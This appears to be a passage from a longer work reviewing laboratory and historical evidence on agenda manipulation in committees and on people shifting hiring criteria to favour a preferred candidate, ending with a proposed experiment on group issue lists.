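In the 1970s, Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to decide which planes to keep for its members. Earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed sharply, and the club planned to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. It asked Levine and Plott to devise an orderly procedure, and they designed an agenda to get the fleet they wanted.

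Earlier discussions and personal acquaintance had given them a rough idea of what the others wanted. They used a model of how people choose between groups of options to work out a series of votes that should lead to their favourite fleet, and the club chose that fleet. *Experiments in Political Economy* (Palfrey 2014), a survey of laboratory research, notes that another option was a Condorcet winner, so it would have beaten their favourite in a direct vote.

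The club met once and used one agenda, so nobody knows what it would have done under a different one. To test how reliable the method was, Levine and Plott also ran laboratory committees. They described the club in *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) and reported the laboratory work a year later. Both articles came from one working paper, *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (1975), so they are two tests of the same model by the same team.

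### Votes between groups of options

Their agendas asked voters to choose between sets of options instead of single ones. Palfrey explains this kind of agenda with a choice of restaurants. Suppose three friends rank four restaurants as follows:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend 1 | expensive Italian | cheap Italian | cheap American | expensive American |
| Friend 2 | cheap Italian | expensive Italian | cheap American | expensive American |
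| Friend 3 | cheap American | expensive Italian | cheap Italian | expensive American |

A majority prefers the expensive Italian restaurant to each of the others. If the friends vote on cuisine first, friends 1 and 2 choose Italian, and the expensive Italian restaurant then wins. If they vote on price first, friends 2 and 3 choose cheap, because each one's favourite restaurant is cheap and both want to avoid the expensive American one. The cheap Italian restaurant then beats the cheap American one, so the order of the two questions changes the result.

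Friend 3 could have prevented this by looking ahead. "Cheap" leads to the cheap Italian restaurant and "expensive" leads to the expensive one, which friend 3 likes better. But to do that, friend 3 would need to know how the other two will vote at the next step.

In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Plott and Levine assumed that, when voting between sets of options, some people pick the set containing the option they like best, some avoid the set containing the option they like least, and others compare the average value of the options in each set. Plott and Levine used pilot experiments to estimate how common each rule was, then designed agendas for committees of 21 people choosing among five options.

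The participants earned different amounts depending on which option won, and each knew only their own payoffs. Option A would have beaten every other option in a direct vote. The participants could discuss the choice, but they couldn't state their exact payoffs, offer side payments, make threats or take straw votes on the later stages of the agenda.

Plott and Levine predicted that an option other than A would win on most of the agendas. They predicted the winner correctly on every agenda except one, where the committee chose A. That committee was the only one they allowed to take a straw vote on the later stages.

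The straw vote would explain the failure, because members could tell from it where each choice would lead, but one committee is weak evidence. The other committees don't show that people are bad at strategic voting, because their members had almost no information on which to base a strategy. Plott and Levine said only that control was possible within some range of circumstances, whose limits they didn't yet know.

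*Communication and Agenda Influence* (Cohen, Levine and Plott, 1978) describes an experiment that encouraged members to talk and interact, since ordinary conversation might have revealed what the group would do next. The agenda was still a predominant influence on the result. A lively discussion may therefore be less of a threat to a manipulator than one member asking for a show of hands on the group's next choice.

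### Do members learn to look ahead?

Herzberg and Wilson (1988), in *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting*, made it as easy as they could to work out a sophisticated vote. Each committee had one human member and four computerised voters. The human member knew how the computers ranked the options and that they would vote sincerely at every step, so their later votes were predictable. The agendas had four, six or eight options and took three, five or seven votes respectively.

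On all three agendas, sincere voting still produced the result more often than strategic voting. Complexity doesn't fully explain this, since the strategic result was most common with six options, not four. Participants could practise without pay as often as they liked and did so about five times on average, but those who practised more did not vote more strategically. Each then played only once for money. Palfrey also suspects that hearing about computers that voted sincerely may have encouraged people to do the same.

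Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, gave people more experience by having committees vote on two-step agendas ten times. In some sessions, members knew how many voters had each set of preferences, while in others they knew only their own preferences. Some members got new preferences at every meeting, and others kept the same ones until the group reached the strategic result.

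Members voted sincerely at first and more strategically as they gained experience. Keeping the same preferences from one meeting to the next encouraged strategic voting more than announcing everyone's preferences did, probably because a member who has seen an agenda lead to a bad result can vote differently when the same choice comes up again, without having to work out the later votes from a table of preferences.

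A chair therefore has the best chance of manipulating a group that meets once, like the flying club. A committee that faces the same dispute every year is harder to steer, especially when only some members have learned to vote strategically, because the chair needs different agendas for sincere and strategic voters.

### The Powell amendment

The school-aid fight of the 1950s is a useful comparison because members of the US House of Representatives have plenty of experience with agendas. In 1956 the House adopted Powell's amendment on segregated schools and then rejected the amended bill, each time by roughly thirty votes. Riker argues that the bill would have passed without the amendment, which split the bill's supporters.

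The House voted between the amended bill and the plain one, and between the amended bill and no bill, but never between the plain bill and no bill. A majority for the plain bill over no bill therefore has to be inferred, and without it there is no cycle. The amended bill lost by about thirty votes, so a net of around fifteen of its opponents would have had to support the plain bill for it to pass. If they were against federal aid in any form, the amendment changed nothing.

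John Gilmour's *The Powell Amendment Voting Cycle: An Obituary* (2001) rejects the claim that there was a voting cycle, and Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) disputes Riker's historical cases more generally. The Powell Amendment is therefore weak evidence that a new option can defeat a bill that would otherwise have passed, although it illustrates well how this could happen.

Riker's reading also doesn't explain why Northern Democrats who wanted a school bill didn't vote against the amendment. Arthur Denzau, Riker and Kenneth Shepsle addressed this question in *Farquharson and Fenno* (1985). Legislators have to explain their votes to constituents, and a vote against an anti-segregation amendment would have been hard to explain as a tactic to help schools. Laboratory participants have no constituents to answer to. Experienced politicians may recognize the strategic vote and still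 be unable to cast it because they couldn't justify it to constituents, so a manipulator can choose an amendment that opponents would be ashamed to reject.

### Setters who take less than they could

McKelvey's theorem doesn't predict what a group will choose when it has no unbeatable option and nobody controls its agenda. Fiorina and Plott tested this in 1978. According to Palfrey, they ran 65 committees of five, each of which chose a point on a blackboard. Members earned more the closer the chosen point was to their own ideal point. Anyone could propose a change at any time, and a majority could end the meeting.

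When an unbeatable point existed, the committees tended to finish near it, though only 10 out of 50 finished exactly on it. When the experimenters moved one member's ideal point slightly, so that no unbeatable point remained, the results still clustered similarly. This shows that the lack of an unbeatable point doesn't by itself make a group's decisions scatter. Nobody was steering these committees, so the results don't show whether a chair could follow one of McKelvey's paths.

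A person with formal control over what reaches a vote can move the result. In Kormendi and Plott (1980), *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, some committees had a gatekeeper who could block any proposal. In theory, the result can then fall anywhere from the point that would be unbeatable without a gatekeeper to the gatekeeper's ideal. Palfrey reports that the committees' choices closely fitted this prediction.

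Eavey and Miller's 1984 experiment, which Palfrey's survey also covers, was closer to Romer and Rosenthal's model of the budget-setting official. Setters knew everyone's payoffs, but voters knew only their own. Some setters could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, others could make another if voters rejected the first, and a comparison group had no setter.

Without an agenda setter, committees usually chose the median result. With one, results moved in the setter's favour, but by less than the theory allows. Setters offered voters much more than the minimum needed for a majority. Those who could make only one offer did no better than those who could make several, although a credible refusal to negotiate should have strengthened their position.

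Palfrey compares this with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Proposers in that game also only partly exploit their position. But Eavey and Miller's groups could talk and haggle at length, and nobody had practised, so a persuasive voter or a timid setter may have affected the outcome. As of 2014, Palfrey knew of no attempt to repeat the experiment under the stricter procedures now usual.

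Fairness may have played a part too. In another experiment, Eavey and Miller gave small committees a choice in which the unbeatable option differed from the one that gave everyone a reasonable payoff. Eight out of ten committees chose the fair option. Salant and Goodstein suggest instead that people don't bother to upset a result for a small gain. On either account, a manipulator who knows how members rank the options but not how much each stands to gain or lose is missing important information.

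People don't necessarily resent being steered. In Plott and Merlob's *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, a designer could use a group's subcommittees, chairs and voting rules to move its decisions towards the designer's own preferences, and the participants still thought the process was fair.

### Ordering unrelated proposals

In theory, order should matter much less when a committee votes yes or no on a series of separate proposals, because the result of one vote doesn't remove any option from the next. Fischbacher and Schudy (2020), in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, found that order can still matter a good deal, because people return favours.

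Their groups of three voted on three proposals in turn. Each proposal gave one member 6 points and cost each of the others 2:

| | Member A | Member B | Member C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A passes | +6 | −2 | −2 |
| Proposal B passes | −2 | +6 | −2 |
| Proposal C passes | −2 | −2 | +6 |
| All three pass | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Selfish members would reject every proposal, since each one hurts a majority. Nobody has a reason to help on the last vote, so nobody can expect a reward for helping earlier. But if some members return favours, others can benefit from supporting an early proposal in the hope of getting votes for their own later. The member whose proposal comes first then has the best position, because they get support without having to rely on anyone to return a favour.

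The study used data from 225 people at the University of Konstanz, who played 12 rounds with changing partners. In some groups a chair chose the order, and in others a computer drew it at random. Some groups could see how each person voted, while others saw only the result. The participants couldn't communicate.

Most chairs put their own proposal in a favourable place on the agenda and benefited from doing so, especially when votes were public. Members who had come last on the agenda supported the chair's proposal less often, but mainly when votes were secret, and not enough to deter the chairs. Members who benefited from the order supported the chair more. Chairs also returned support more often than other members did, which helped to sustain the exchange of support. More proposals passed than under a random order, so the group as a whole gained from having a chair.

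The manipulation here was mild, since each proposal created a net gain of 2 points. The experiment also had no default order, so chairs had to choose one. Other members may therefore have judged them less harshly than they would judge a chair who rearranged an existing agenda.

Casella (2011), in *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, tested a different reason why the order might matter. Each member had one vote on each of three proposals, plus one bonus vote to use on any of them. This system, called storable votes, lets people put more weight on decisions they care about. A chair might try to get the others to use their bonus votes before presenting the proposal the chair cares about most.

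In Casella's model, members don't know one another's preferences, and in theory the chair has a smaller advantage. For example, a chair who always puts their top priority in the same position on the agenda can show the others where their bonus vote will go, which gives the others a reason to use theirs elsewhere. Casella calculated that a chair who managed this would do only about 1% to 2% better than the other members in groups of three, and 1% or less in groups of four.

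She ran nine sessions at New York University with 112 students, in groups of three or four. The computer drew each student's value for each proposal at random, from −100 to 100. Chairs put their most important proposal first 39% of the time, second 19% and third 42%. About four in ten chairs always put it in the same position, but the other members didn't pick up the signal. None of the 19 groups had a chair whose consistent habit was adopted by all the chairs who followed.

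In groups of four, chairs earned between 0.4% and 0.6% more than the others. In groups of three, the difference was always below 1%. Most students used the bonus vote on the proposal they cared about most, whoever had set the order, and this protected them. When the computer set the order, students departed from the theoretically best use of the vote in 8% of rounds. When a chair set it, they departed from the strategy of ignoring the chair's signals in 10% of rounds.

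Casella's chairs knew less than the chairs in Konstanz, who could see exactly which proposal each member wanted. Casella's chairs also had to fix the order in advance and couldn't add or remove proposals. Casella suspects that more powerful chairs would gain little as well, but left that for later work. Together, the two experiments suggest that setting the order of separate decisions gives a chair some advantage when members know who wants what and can see who has helped them, and almost none when they don't.

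### Changing the criteria to fit the candidate

All of these manipulators change what the group votes on. Members can also change what counts as a good option, as Alan does when he drops fuel use to help car 1. Psychologists have found that people do something similar when they judge job applicants.

In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Luis Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate an applicant for police chief. The applicant was either a man or a woman, and was either streetwise or well educated. Participants also rated how important such qualities were for the job. They saw the same strengths in men and women with the same record, but gave more weight to whichever qualities the male applicant had. For a job in women's studies, the advantage went to women.

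Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley reported a related pattern in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (2004). People choosing between a man and a woman for a construction job tended to prefer the man, and justified the choice by whichever qualification he had more of, education or experience.

Uhlmann and Cohen then had some participants commit to their hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared. This is good evidence that shifting criteria caused the bias. If participants had shifted their criteria only to justify a decision they had already made, committing to criteria first would not have changed the decision. The experiment is also the closest thing to a test of the remedy for issue lists, which is to have members state their issues before they see the options.

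The test left out some conditions that committees face. Participants made hypothetical decisions alone, without having to persuade colleagues or merge lists. They also couldn't guess which criteria would help the applicant they would later favour. A committee member who knows that a friend will apply can commit early to criteria that favour the friend, so the commitment has to come before anyone knows who the candidates are.

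It is harder to tell whether people shift criteria on purpose. In the police chief experiment, each participant saw only one applicant, so nobody had an earlier standard to abandon, and the shift appears only when the groups are compared. A participant who sincerely believed that police chiefs need education would give the same answers as one who said so to get a man hired. Uhlmann and Cohen think that people can redefine merit in this way and still believe they are objective.

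In the basic issue-list game, it may not matter much whether members manipulate the agenda deliberately. With two options, the partisan list is best whatever the others do, so someone who drifts into it without noticing does as well as someone who calculates it. The person who drifts into it may even do better in a group that makes members defend their lists, because they believe what they are saying.

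Deliberate manipulation and wishful thinking can lead to different lists when a member's best list depends on other people. With three options, a strategic member may need to leave out an issue on which their favourite scores well, and Alan may add top speed just because Betty has named it. Wishful thinking about a candidate wouldn't produce either choice. If most shifts aren't deliberate, the models of strategic choice will describe members' first lists better than their revisions.

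### Groups that choose their own issues

No published experiment appears to have let group members submit issue lists, see one another's, and revise their own to win. The evidence above comes from people who voted on an agenda someone else set, proposed options, or judged a candidate alone.

Such an experiment would be simple to set up. Participants would first list the issues that matter in choosing a car, before seeing any cars. They would then learn how the cars score and which one would earn them the most money, and submit a list to the group. The difference between the two lists would measure how much each person's list changed once money was at stake. Some groups would pool their lists, and others would keep only the issues that every member listed. The second kind of group should end in deadlock if everyone is trying to win.

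People can draw up a partisan list without looking ahead, so they might learn to do it faster than Eckel and Holt's participants learned to vote strategically. But existing results give some reason to expect departures from the theory. People who settle for fair results, or who return favours as participants did in Konstanz, might leave some of their opponents' issues on the list. The shared list could then produce decisions where the theory predicts none.

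Real deliberation also has a moderator, who can influence which issues come up without submitting a list. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* reports an experiment in a real decision-making process, in which moderators changed participants' attitudes and behaviour by expressing their own views, even in a limited way. Moderators of deliberative polls are trained not to express their views. Neither the training nor the experiment covers a moderator who keeps quiet about the options but spends most of the meeting on the issues that favour one of them.
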